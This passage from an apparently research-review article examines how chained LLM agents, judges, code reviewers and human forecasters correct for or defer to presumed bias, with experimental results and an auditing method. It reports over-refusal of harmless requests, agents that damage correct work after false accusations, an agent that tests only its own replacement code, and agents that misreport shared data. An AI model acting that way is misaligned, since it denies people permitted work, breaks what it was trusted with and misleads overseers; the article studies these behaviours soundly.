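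Further training produced the largest improvement. The researchers had copies of Qwen play batches of simulated games, then adjusted the model to make the decisions from lower-cost games more likely. In the 25-week game, the average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, and the cost of the worst run fell from $2,847 to $1,353. After training, no agent in any of the 30 test runs ordered 100 or more cases in a week.

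This worked only when a single model learned from all four roles. When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They conclude that training needs cost information from the whole chain. But the successful version they report also judged each decision by the later costs of the agent's own firm, so the pooled experience may have mattered more than a shared goal. A company that can't see its partners' data would have neither the pooled experience nor the shared goal.

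We can't tell from these remedies whether agents were correcting for a presumed bias. A cap limits a large order whatever the reason for it, and customer data helps both agents that distrust their neighbour's orders and agents that misread them.

### Large orders that come from batching

Small reasoning models can produce a severe bullwhip effect just by ordering in bursts. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three such models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, in a four-firm supply chain adapted from a classroom game. Customers wanted about 12 units in each of 12 periods. In some games, a fire destroyed the last supplier's stock and stopped its production for three periods.

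The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times as large as that of customer demand, and the last supplier's was 13 to 179 times as large. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, even though placing an order had no fixed cost. A typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units.

Those orders add up to 126 units, while customers wanted about 144, and the retailer started with 24 in stock. A retailer inflating orders to offset an expected shortfall would probably have ordered more than it sold. This retailer's orders were uneven, but their total was not excessive. The totals are therefore worth checking before anyone treats a jump from 0 to 24 as a sign of suspicion.

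The experiment also shows how easily a small test can mislead. Amar ran each condition with only three sequences of customer demand. When Luna replayed the games with the fire, with the same demand and no technical failures, the last supplier's ratio in one game rose from 8.0 to 134.2. In an earlier round, failed calls to the models were recorded as orders of zero, which made the bullwhip effect look worse.

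It isn't clear why these chains were so much less stable than the typhoon chains in normal weather. The models were smaller, but the games also differed. In Amar's game, firms lose orders they can't fill instead of owing the goods, and they can't spend more cash than they have.

### What information sharing changes

A stronger agent in a weak chain can raise the chain's total cost. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) mixed stronger reasoners (DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5) with weaker ones (DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1) in the beer game, running each combination 32 times. When they replaced only the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer with a stronger model, that firm's own cost fell but the total cost rose. A stronger retailer brought moderate gains.

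The researchers attribute this to self-interest and to agents overlooking goods on order. The self-interest is unsurprising, because each agent's goal in the experiment was to minimise its own cost.

When all agents could see every firm's stock and backlog, the pattern disappeared. Sharing this information also helped teams whose four agents all used the same model.

| Team | Average order variance, without and with sharing | Total cost, without and with sharing |
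|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, weaker | 39.4 → 20.2 | 751 → 585 |
| DeepSeek, stronger | 29.4 → 17.7 | 487 → 407 |
| GPT, weaker | 58.5 → 40.4 | 642 → 586 |
| GPT, stronger | 31.4 → 13.7 | 567 → 412 |

Some of the improvement may have come from the instructions. The researchers asked agents with shared information to make "globally optimal decisions", but told the other agents to decide solely from their own local state. Separating the effect of the instructions from that of shared information would require giving both groups the same goal.

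Firms may not need to share information with the whole chain. *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (2026), by many of the same researchers, found that sharing between two neighbouring firms helped about as much as sharing among all four. Replacing two weak agents with stronger ones also made the chain steadier. The stronger agents shared information with each other, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result.

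Shared information can also lead agents to imitate one another. In *AIM-Bench* (2025), Zhao, Xie and colleagues tested five models in the beer game, and all five produced a bullwhip effect, measured as a ratio of standard deviations instead of variances. In one comparison, sharing information about partners reduced Qwen-2.5's ratio from 13.78 to 4.45. GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, but the researchers say the model had begun to copy its partners' actions.

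The kind of information agents share also matters. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), agents that shared their orders and wrote out their reasoning still over- and under-reacted for more than ten rounds after demand doubled. When agents instead shared how their decisions would change if conditions changed, the chain settled within three or four rounds and its cost fell from $7,300 to $4,251. An agent that knows how its neighbour will respond has less need to guess, but this result doesn't show that the agents had been presuming a bias in their neighbours.

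In most of these experiments the software supplied the shared figures, so agents had no reason to doubt them, but real partners may lie. *Sharing is caring* (2026) studied simulated inventory agents that could misreport their data. When demand was high, lying was the most successful strategy, although it gained the factory only 0.9% and cost the retailer 0.7%. Even a small gain gives a receiver some reason to start discounting the figures it receives.

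### Whether the agents' reasons mention a neighbour's bias

The few agents' reasons quoted in these papers refer to stock and events, not to a neighbour's habits. In the typhoon experiment, a Sonnet retailer justified a larger order by "a possible port suspension around day 17-20". In *MANGO Arena*, the example reason is that "current stock and incoming shipments should cover demand". Long and colleagues asked their agents only for a number. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, the researchers describe a player wondering whether a customer is panicking, but this is their own account of the beer game, not an agent's. They add that their framework doesn't model how an agent might detect and adapt to a partner's limited rationality.

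The retailer's reason still implies that it expects the firms above it to run out, since it doesn't buy through the port and a closure would affect it only if they did. That expectation may be a sound forecast rather than a correction for a bias. The printed prompt also omits the fact that the importer has received the same warning. If the retailer knew this, and knew that the importer was already holding a buffer, it might see no need for its own.

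Joo and colleagues have published every response, so anyone can check whether the agents' reasons mention suppliers or customers. This could turn up examples of distrust but couldn't rule it out, because a one-sentence reason may omit much of what influenced the order.

### An experiment that would isolate correction

*EnterpriseBench* (2026) is a convenient starting point for a test that changes only what an agent believes about its neighbour. In its supply-chain game, one LLM agent runs the retailer, while the wholesaler, distributor and factory follow fixed equations. Customer demand jumps from 100 to 400 units, so the experimenter should first hold it at 100 so that the agent doesn't need to forecast it.

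The agent then plays several weeks with a supplier that delivers every order in full. At that point the experimenter makes copies of the game that differ in one sentence about the supplier. Suppose the agent needs 100 units that week.

| What the prompt says about the supplier | Expected order |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100, or more if the agent presumes a shortfall |
| It will deliver every order in full | 100 |
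| It will deliver 80% of each order and cancel the rest | 125 if the agent corrects fully |
| It will deliver between 80% and 120% of each order, and 100% on average | 100 plus any margin for uncertainty |

The second row is the baseline. If agents order more when the prompt doesn't describe the supplier, they were already presuming a shortfall. The third row shows how strongly they correct for a bias they have been told about, and the fourth shows how much they add for uncertainty alone. The first order after the new sentence is the cleanest measure, because later deliveries would reveal the supplier's real behaviour. Each version needs many runs and several wordings, because Luna's results changed a lot between identical games and Qwen's changed a lot with a new phrase.

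The experimenter can test for compounding by having LLM agents run the wholesaler and distributor too, and telling all three agents that their suppliers will deliver only 80% of what they order. If each agent corrects fully and takes the order it receives as real demand, the retailer orders 125 units, the wholesaler 156 and the distributor 195, while customers still want 100. In a second version, each agent also learns how much of the order it received is an allowance for short delivery, and may ship only the rest. If the agents then stop passing the allowance on, the factory should receive an order for 125.

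## Checking whether models and people correct or defer to each other

Outside supply chains, there is clearer evidence that LLM agents defer to earlier links than that they discount them. Deference pushes a value further in the direction it already leans, while correction pushes it back. But an agent may also push a value back simply because its own honest estimate differs, so the clearest test is again to change what the agent believes about its neighbour, which few of the experiments below do.

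### Models that build on an earlier answer

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, gave chains of four identical agents 70 decisions, such as which of three people should receive a work visa. The three people differed in age, gender and race. Each agent expressed its preference as probabilities across the three people and gave a reason, which all later agents could read.

The researchers counted any departure from an even three-way split as bias and measured it with the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality. As they calculate it, the coefficient is two-thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities, so a 60/20/20 split scores 0.267 and a 70/20/10 split scores 0.4.

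| Model | First agent | Fourth agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.099 | 0.163 | +65% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 | 0.212 | +52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 | 0.384 | +42% |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 | 0.109 | +41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.133 | 0.186 | +39% |
| GLM-4v-flash | 0.151 | 0.194 | +29% |
| Step-1-flash | 0.070 | 0.085 | +22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.149 | 0.119 | −20% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the average gap between the most and least favoured person grew from about 15 percentage points to 24. Li and colleagues think that the first agent's answer often leans one way by chance, that the agent gives a weak reason for it, and that later agents treat this reason as evidence. One comparison of DeepSeek chains supports this explanation, because the bias grew more when agents read all the earlier reasoning than when they read only the previous agent's.

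However, a wider gap doesn't always mean more prejudice, because a chain that became more confident in a good reason would also score as more biased. In one published example, the agents sensibly give a low probability to a candidate who claims 100 years of work experience. The prompts also told agents to consider age, race and gender. Still, the final choices of a DeepSeek-V3 chain favoured younger people, women and Black people, so at least part of its preference was demographic.

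The researchers also added a sentence to a visa case saying that young people often accomplish innovative things. The first agent gave the youngest applicant a probability of 0.6, compared with 0.4 without the sentence. The second agent raised it to 0.7, where it stayed, so most of the change came from the sentence itself.

The agent closest to a corrector in these chains evaluated the quality of the others' analyses. Bias, measured by variance, fell at this step for six of the eight models and rose for two. It then rose for all eight when the last agent summarised the discussion, so the six lost at least some of their improvement. The reviewing agent may have been offsetting a bias it detected in the others, or it may just have been less confident.

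Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced the bias themselves, which makes its source easier to trace. Their agents predicted whether students would pass or fail a course, and a hidden instruction told some agents to favour one gender in borderline cases. The researchers compared each group's predicted failure rate with its rate in the same system without the instruction, then added the fall in the favoured group's rate to the rise in the other group's.

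The table gives this shift in percentage points for 395 mathematics students when the instruction favoured women.

| Set-up | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3.6+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased predictor alone | 8.8 | 17.1 | 38.7 | 29.0 | 29.6 |
| Biased predictor and neutral explainer | 16.5 | 7.6 | 47.6 | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| The same, plus a statistical predictor and a neutral judge | 3.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
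| Predictor, explainer and judge all biased | 10.3 | 9.0 | 36.6 | 8.3 | 14.3 |

The explainer is an LLM agent that summarises patterns in the data for the predictor. Adding a neutral explainer reduced the shift for three models and increased it for two. The statistical predictor and the judge then cut the average shift by 74%.

Wu and colleagues attribute this cut to cases where the two predictors agree, because the system then uses the statistical predictor's probability. But if both predict "pass", the system predicts a pass whichever probability it uses. If the failure rates count pass-or-fail predictions, the improvement must have come from the judge's decisions when the two disagree.

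The judge had an independent prediction to compare with the biased one, but no warning of bias. Comparing predictions is closer to using the duplicate channels Downs recommended than to discounting a suspect source.

The paper also concludes that biased agents together produce more bias than the sum of their separate effects. In the mathematics data, this holds clearly only for Gemini 3, where the separate shifts add up to 18.8 points and the joint shift is 36.6. GPT-5.4's joint shift exceeds the sum by about three points, which is within the margin of error. For the other three models, the joint shift is smaller than the sum.

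### Advice from experts, friends and other models

An agent that corrects for its neighbour has to treat the same answer differently depending on who gave it. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested whether models do this. They asked four models yes-or-no questions, 300 from each of three sets, and told them that a group of experts, friends or other LLMs had all given the same answer, which was wrong about half the time. The table shows how often the models followed a wrong answer from a group of nine.

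| Questions | Experts | Other LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other LLMs. Without advice, the models got 10–12% of the reading questions wrong, so wrong answers from other LLMs added only about five percentage points to the error rate, while wrong answers from experts added about 25.

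The models gave some sources more weight than others, but that isn't the same as correcting for a bias. A model that trusts a friend less moves less far towards the friend's answer, whereas a model that presumed the friend was wrong would move away from it. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could see how advice changed the odds the model gave to each answer. On the reading questions, a wrong answer from nine friends still multiplied the odds of that answer by about 10, compared with about 40 for other LLMs and 2,900 for experts.

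A better test of correction would use labels that suggest which way a source errs. People respond to such labels. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific results less credible after learning that the work was privately funded.

If a model did correct for a known bias, it could easily handle the senders in Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), *Truthful AI Advisors*. In that study, models played the sender in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. In terms of the earlier contractor example, the model knows how long a job will take, somewhere between 0 and 100 days, and wants the client to budget 12 days too many. According to the theory, it should reveal only whether the job will take more or less than 26 days.

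The models typically stated the true length plus 12 days. Telling them to be honest or to maximise their payoff made almost no difference. Some could play the theoretical strategy, though. When the prompt gave the right number of intervals, reasoning models named a correct interval in 20–99% of their messages.

One link could recover the truth by subtracting 12 days. But the receiver in the experiment was a statistical procedure that learned to remove the offset from the messages, not an LLM, so the results don't show whether an LLM would subtract 12 days, subtract 20 or make no correction.

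Deference can also look like overcorrection, because an agent that accepts false criticism may change work that was right. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tasks in which the agent first reached a correct result or took over correct work from an earlier agent. The workspace then included a claim, in a message, a file or elsewhere, that this work had caused a later problem. The agent had no way to check the claim, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

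In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate for an error. The agent realised that removing the certificate would cut off secure access to the site, but removed it anyway. The worst model in the study damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often damaged correct work after finding the evidence that supported it. The paper calls this "destructive over-correction", but the agents were deferring to an accuser, not adjusting for a bias they presumed in whoever did the work.

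Because every accusation was false, an agent that ignored all criticism would have scored perfectly. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a fairer measure, counting both the working parts an agent breaks after mistaken criticism and the faults it fixes after valid criticism. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) similarly has users push agents towards right answers as well as wrong ones.

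The tendency to defer varies between models, so a result from one chain may not carry over to another. Bosnjakovic (2026) scored deference to authority on a five-point scale in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*. Anthropic's models averaged 1.59, while Meta's and Mistral's averaged 1.94. Within four companies, newer models scored lower than older ones on measures of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Li and colleagues tested chains of models from 2024 and early 2025, so their results may overstate how much current models would defer.

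### Judges that receive a warning about bias

Developers often use one LLM to judge other models' answers, and they often presume that the judge is biased, commonly in favour of long answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to tell the judge to penalise unnecessary length. With this instruction, a person corrects for a presumed bias in advance, which helps only if the judge has that bias.

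Not every judge prefers longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was nearly three times as long but no better. Each model's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
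|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length bias | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.24 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

An instruction to penalise length could help the first three judges, but it might worsen Claude Sonnet 4's apparent bias toward shorter answers. That bias may not be real, since the score reflects a difference of only six pairs. All five judges usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete, and a blanket penalty could weaken that preference.

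Something similar has happened with reward models, which score another model's answers during its training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues of two methods for making these scores depend less on length. Both methods more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people did prefer the longer answer, and both reduced overall accuracy.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested the effect of warning three judges about a specific bias before asking them to choose between two answers. The first three rows of the table give the percentage of correct choices without and with the warning. The last row gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge made the same choice after the answers swapped places.

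| Warning about | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citations | 78.8 → 90.6 | 71.2 → 82.8 | 51.0 → 74.8 |
| Confident wording | 99.0 → 99.0 | 92.4 → 96.0 | 92.8 → 96.4 |
| Polished formatting | 97.6 → 96.8 | 95.2 → 94.6 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| The order of the answers | 87.4 → 85.6 | 80.0 → 83.9 | 83.7 → 86.4 |

Across seven biases and three judges, warnings improved the score in 13 cases, lowered it in seven and left one unchanged. The warning about citations helped a great deal, and the losses elsewhere were small, at most 1.8 points.

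But the first three tests could hardly have detected overcorrection. The researchers always attached the fake citation, the confident wording or the polished formatting to the wrong answer, so a judge who rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. A test can show whether a warning makes judges too suspicious only if some correct answers have citations too.

The test of answer order doesn't have this flaw, because a judge that overcorrected and began to favour the second answer would also become inconsistent. In that test, the warning helped two judges and slightly hurt Claude Opus 4.6.

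In the citation results, Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of the 500 pairs wrong without a warning, and the warning fixed 62 of them. Fixing those alone would have raised its accuracy to 91.2%, so the reported 90.6% implies that about three correct choices became wrong.

When the same model instead reviewed its first judgement for bias, it fixed only 28 of the 106 and spoiled no correct ones, so self-review was a weaker correction than the warning but apparently a safer one. The model often identified a citation as fake but still labelled its judgement unbiased.

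### Reviewers that reject correct code

Code review is a natural place to look for overcorrection, since a reviewer's job is to find faults. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement. The models rejected many correct programs, and rejected more when the prompt also asked them to explain and fix faults. Jin and Chen call this an "over-correction bias".

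*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models and found a much smaller problem. Many of the original labels were also wrong. One benchmark's tests never ran, so its programs passed unchecked. Even after an audit, Farrag found 79 supposedly correct programs that failed on valid inputs.

| Correct programs rejected | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
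|---|---|---|
| Original study, average | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, further corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

(The last two rows also include Java programs and use a slightly different method of averaging.) Many of the apparent overcorrections were good reviews. Farrag systematically checked the rejected programs and found that 39 more were faulty. A reviewer had named the fault in 29 of them. Judging whether a link overcorrected therefore requires being sure of the right answer first.

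Asking for a fix raised the rate of false rejections even with the corrected labels. The model may infer from the request that there is something to fix. But neither study varied what the reviewers knew about the program's author, so neither shows that the reviewers were correcting for a careless programmer. Researchers could test this by telling some reviewers that a beginner wrote the code and others that an expert wrote the same code.

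The errors could add up in a chain whatever their cause. If three reviewers in a row each rejected 5.9% of correct programs independently, about 17% would fail at least one review. The real figure is probably lower, because similar reviewers are likely to wrongly reject the same programs. Of 121 fixes proposed for apparently correct programs, 35 failed the tests or didn't run. If fixes were applied automatically, a single review would therefore break about 1.7% of correct programs, leaving real faults for the next reviewer to find.

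Stronger models seem less prone to this. With the explain-and-fix prompt and the audited labels, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of correct programs and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%.

Access to tools didn't guarantee better reviews. Farrag also let a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra, run the programs in one benchmark. The agent accepted no faulty programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it ran commands, it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it didn't test whether the original program needed fixing.

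### People who adjust a model's forecast

When a model passes its output to a person, the person often changes it. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where software produced the first forecast and planners could adjust it. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecast less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

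A planner who makes a large change may know something the software doesn't, such as the loss of a major customer. A small change is more likely to come from habit or a hunch. The preference for raising forecasts suggests optimism, but planners might instead be adding something the software has already counted.

Suppose a shop normally sells 1,000 units and a promotion usually adds 30%. The software includes the promotion in its forecast of 1,300. A planner who thinks the software leaves out promotions adds another 30% and orders 1,690. The planner has made the same mistake as the second reviewer, with the software in place of the first. The forecast and final sales don't show whether the planner made this mistake or was just optimistic, because neither records what the planner thought was missing.

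Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, suggest avoiding this by asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information only they have, instead of asking for their own forecast. In their experiments, this led to more accurate predictions. The planner in the example would have to name the promotion as the missing information, and someone could then check whether the algorithm really lacked it.

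Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) found in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that participants tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. They followed the algorithm too closely when they had useful information and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them which information the algorithm used helped them decide when to depart from it.

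We would expect that improvement if some people had been counting the same factor twice, but it could also come from people making better use of information the algorithm lacked. None of these three studies measured how often people add a factor that the algorithm already includes.

### Instructions written for an older model

People also correct in the other direction, when they write instructions for a model. Suppose a developer wants an agent to search about five sources before answering, but the model tends to do half of what it is told. The developer asks for ten, and the agent searches five. A newer model then replaces the old one and follows the prompt exactly, so it searches ten sources, which costs twice as much and takes twice as long.

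The developer's correction factor of 2, which was right for the old model, is wrong for the new one. Nothing in the prompt shows that ten is an exaggeration, so a colleague who inherits the prompt will probably take ten as the real requirement. If that colleague also expects models to do less than they are asked, they may raise the number again.

Anthropic described this problem in its guidance for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The company warned that the model followed system prompts more closely than its predecessors did, so prompts written to make older models use a tool often enough could make this one use it too often. It recommended replacing emphatic commands in capital letters with ordinary instructions.

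OpenAI's 2025 guide to prompting GPT-5 gave a similar example from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor's prompt had urged models to be thorough when gathering information. That worked for older models, but GPT-5 was already thorough and searched repeatedly on small tasks, so Cursor softened the wording.

These accounts fit the idea of a correction that continues after the bias it was meant to offset is gone, but they are practical advice rather than experiments and don't show how common the problem is. Some developers may use capital letters out of habit, without presuming the model will ignore them.

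### Safeguards that each act as if they were alone

A model may be one of several safeguards against misuse. The company that runs it may also filter requests and answers and monitor accounts. If the model refuses every doubtful request as if nothing else could stop the harm, its caution adds to that of the other safeguards.

Suppose three safeguards together need to stop 99% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, each has to stop only about 78.5%, because 0.215 × 0.215 × 0.215 is about 0.01. If each stops 99% on its own, the three together let through only one harmful request in a million, but they also block far more harmless ones. Three safeguards that each block 2% of harmless requests would together block almost 6%.

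This argument is weakest in assuming that the safeguards fail independently. A cleverly worded request that gets past the model may also get past the filters, particularly if they are similar models. In the extreme case where all three fail on exactly the same requests, each one does need to reach 99%. A model also usually has no information about which other safeguards a product has, so refusing less on the assumption that they will catch its mistakes is a guess, as is refusing more on the assumption that they won't.

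The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude that it is not the only safeguard against misuse, since Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude often have their own. It also says that excessive caution has real downsides and is not a safe default. For a few extreme cases, such as help with weapons capable of mass casualties, it sets absolute limits that don't depend on other safeguards.

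An older experiment shows how two layers of caution can combine. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them with its standard system prompt, which instructed it to be safe, and 14% without it. Training had already made the model cautious, and the system prompt added more caution about the same risk.

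Those rates are from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models. The comparison also doesn't show that Llama 2 assumed it was the last safeguard, because the system prompt changed its instructions, not its information about other safeguards. A direct test would keep the instructions the same and tell the model, truthfully, either that a separate filter checks every answer or that nothing else does. If the model refused fewer harmless requests when told about the filter, at least some of its caution would come from its assumptions about the rest of the chain.

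## Measuring corrections in a working chain

An auditor can measure a link's corrections by comparing what it receives with what it sends. Finding out why the link makes them usually takes an experiment, because a 15% cut looks the same in the records whether the link presumes padding, has spotted a mistake or knows the job has shrunk. It makes sense to start with the records and change the chain last, since links that notice a change may behave differently afterwards.

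### Step 1: log inputs as well as outputs

For each case, the log should contain the value each link received, the value it sent, the sender's name and any accompanying text. Both values are needed because an estimate may change between one link's output and the next link's input. Suppose software converts hours into eight-hour days and drops the fraction, so an estimate of 100 hours becomes 12 days, or 96 hours. If the next link passes that on unchanged, a log of outputs alone would make it look as if the link had cut the estimate by 4%.

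With LLM agents, the input also includes instructions, earlier messages and search results. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and used an LLM-based tool to look for the step that caused each failure. The tool found the right step in 30% of runs when it had complete records, but in only 19% when the inputs were removed. Removing the descriptions of the system and its agents lowered accuracy less, to 23%, so an auditor who can't store everything should give priority to the inputs.

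### Step 2: insert cases with a known answer

The auditor can calculate correction factors from the log alone, but needs true values to tell whether a correction helped. Finished jobs can supply these values because their hours were recorded. They also look realistic, though a reviewer may remember them. Invented jobs can have an exact answer but are harder to make convincing.

Varying the bias in the inserted cases also helps. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did this with models that sent reports, using 200 known values for each combination of five bias levels and three prompts. An auditor could send reviewers the same 100-hour job with an estimate of 100, 110 or 125 hours. A reviewer who cuts 20% every time is assuming a fixed bias, while one who always returns about 100 hours is probably checking the work.

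### Step 3: estimate each link's factor

The auditor averages the log ratios and converts the result back into a factor:

ln(correction factor) = average of ln(output ÷ input)

Averaging the plain ratios would be misleading. A link that halves one value and doubles the next has an average ratio of 1.25, although the two changes cancel. The logs of the ratios average zero, which gives a factor of 1. A rejected estimate has a ratio of zero, which has no log, so the auditor has to count rejections separately.

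Suppose the audit finds that the source overstates by 10% and that the four links after it have factors of 1.00, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.82. For a true value of 100, the product formula gives these results:

| | Factor | Value sent | Error | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | – | 110 | 10% too high | – |
| Link 1 | 1.00 | 110 | 10% too high | none |
| Link 2 | 0.85 | 93.5 | 6.5% too low | 3.5 points better |
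| Link 3 | 0.88 | 82.3 | 17.7% too low | 11.2 points worse |
| Link 4 | 0.82 | 67.5 | 32.5% too low | 14.8 points worse |

The chain's final estimate is 67% of the true value. Link 4 is the one to examine first, because it makes the largest cut, and the value it receives is already too low. If link 4 passed values on unchanged, the estimate would be 82% of the true value. If link 2 or link 3 did so instead, it would be 79% or 77%. Link 2 is the only link that improves the estimate, though it cuts a little too much, since a factor of 0.91 would have been exact.

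Business forecasters call the last column *forecast value added*. *FVA A Reality Check* describes the method as comparing the performance of successive steps and giving a negative score to any step that makes the forecast worse. At four companies, planners changed 75% of the forecasts their software produced, and Fildes and Goodwin (2007) consider this far too many in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. At the consumer-goods company Newell Rubbermaid, planners go through the reports with sales and marketing staff to trace how a forecast evolved, according to SupplyChainBrain.

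The method also compares each step with a naive forecast, such as last month's sales repeated. *Typical Business Forecasting Process* (2016), from the software company SAS, likens this forecast to the placebo in a drug trial. The naive forecast is often more accurate. In two datasets described in SAS's *The Empirical Evidence* (2013), it beat the company's own forecast for over a quarter of the products. For a chain that estimates how long jobs will take, the naive forecast could be the average time that similar jobs took.

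A link's forecast value added depends on its position in the chain. If link 4 came straight after the source, it would turn 110 into 90.2 and get a slightly positive score, and the error would be attributed to the links after it. Its correction factor would still be 0.82, so the factor is a better basis for comparing links, although the score shows where the value went wrong.

### Step 4: send the same value under different labels

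To find out why link 4 cuts so much, the auditor can send it the same estimate twice with the same supporting details, labeled once as the engineer's original figure and once as a figure from which a reviewer has already removed the padding. The link's skill and its information about the work are the same both times, so over enough trials the difference in its cuts isolates its correction for presumed bias.

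Suppose link 4 turns 100 hours into 82 under the first label and 97 under the second. Dividing 82 by 97 gives 0.845, so the link takes off about 15% for presumed padding and another 3% for other reasons. In the real chain, two links cut the estimate before it reaches link 4. If an accurate label had the same effect there, the chain's final estimate would be 80% of the true figure instead of 67%. False labels could lead to bad decisions on live work, so the auditor should use inserted cases or a copy of the chain.

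Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence (2008), in *Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts*, ran a similar test on 86 business students. Each student saw 18 artificial share-price charts, each with a forecast for the following week that the student could change. Half of the students were told that the forecasts came straight from software, and the other half that an expert had already adjusted them, though both groups saw identical forecasts.

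Students changed 73% of the "original" forecasts and 72% of the "adjusted" ones, and their changes to the adjusted ones were slightly larger. They also changed 84% of the ranges that came with the original forecasts and 79% of those that came with the adjusted ones. This small difference in ranges was statistically significant, but the analysis treated each student's 18 answers as independent, which probably overstates the evidence.

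In interviews, however, most students who had original forecasts said they would have changed adjusted ones less, so relying on their answers would have been misleading here too.

The label may have been too vague, since students complained that they didn't know what the expert had changed or why. In a second experiment, students changed 77% of an expert's adjusted forecasts when no reasons were given and 52% when reasons were given. A label such as "20% removed for padding" is therefore likely to be a better test than "adjusted". Both labels should also mention the same reviewer, because otherwise a smaller cut might only mean that the link trusts experts.

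Experiments with LLMs suggest further precautions. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 13 models and 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style. One passage was by the French writer Raymond Queneau and the other was by GPT-4.

| Labels | Models choosing GPT-4's passage | People choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% |
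| Swapped | 64.1% | 61.5% |

The unlabelled condition shows how evaluators judge without any cue about the author. Haverals and Martin also repeated the test on models using other labels, including "written by an award-winning AI", and found a similar bias, so no single phrase was responsible.

An effect found in one task may not appear in another. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) labelled faulty arguments as written by people or by AI. The labels influenced the 505 human participants, but the judgements of three LLMs stayed comparatively stable. An auditor therefore has to test the links on the work the chain does.

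The auditor should measure what a link does with a value as well as how the link rates it. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) compared prompts that differed only in the line naming an answer's author. Averaged over 40 model versions, models rated an answer 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to them rather than to another model. But in a matching test with wrong answers, all 34 versions corrected every answer under both labels.

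No model in these LLM experiments was told that someone had already corrected for a bias. The results help in designing a label test, but they don't predict how an agent would respond to that information.

### Step 5: repeat runs and use enough cases

An LLM may answer the same prompt differently each time. Satla and Nagaraj tested GPT-4o on 50 questions, then relabeled the answer options. Eleven answers changed, but four also changed when they repeated the original prompt exactly. Without the repeat, they might have attributed all 11 changes to the new labels.

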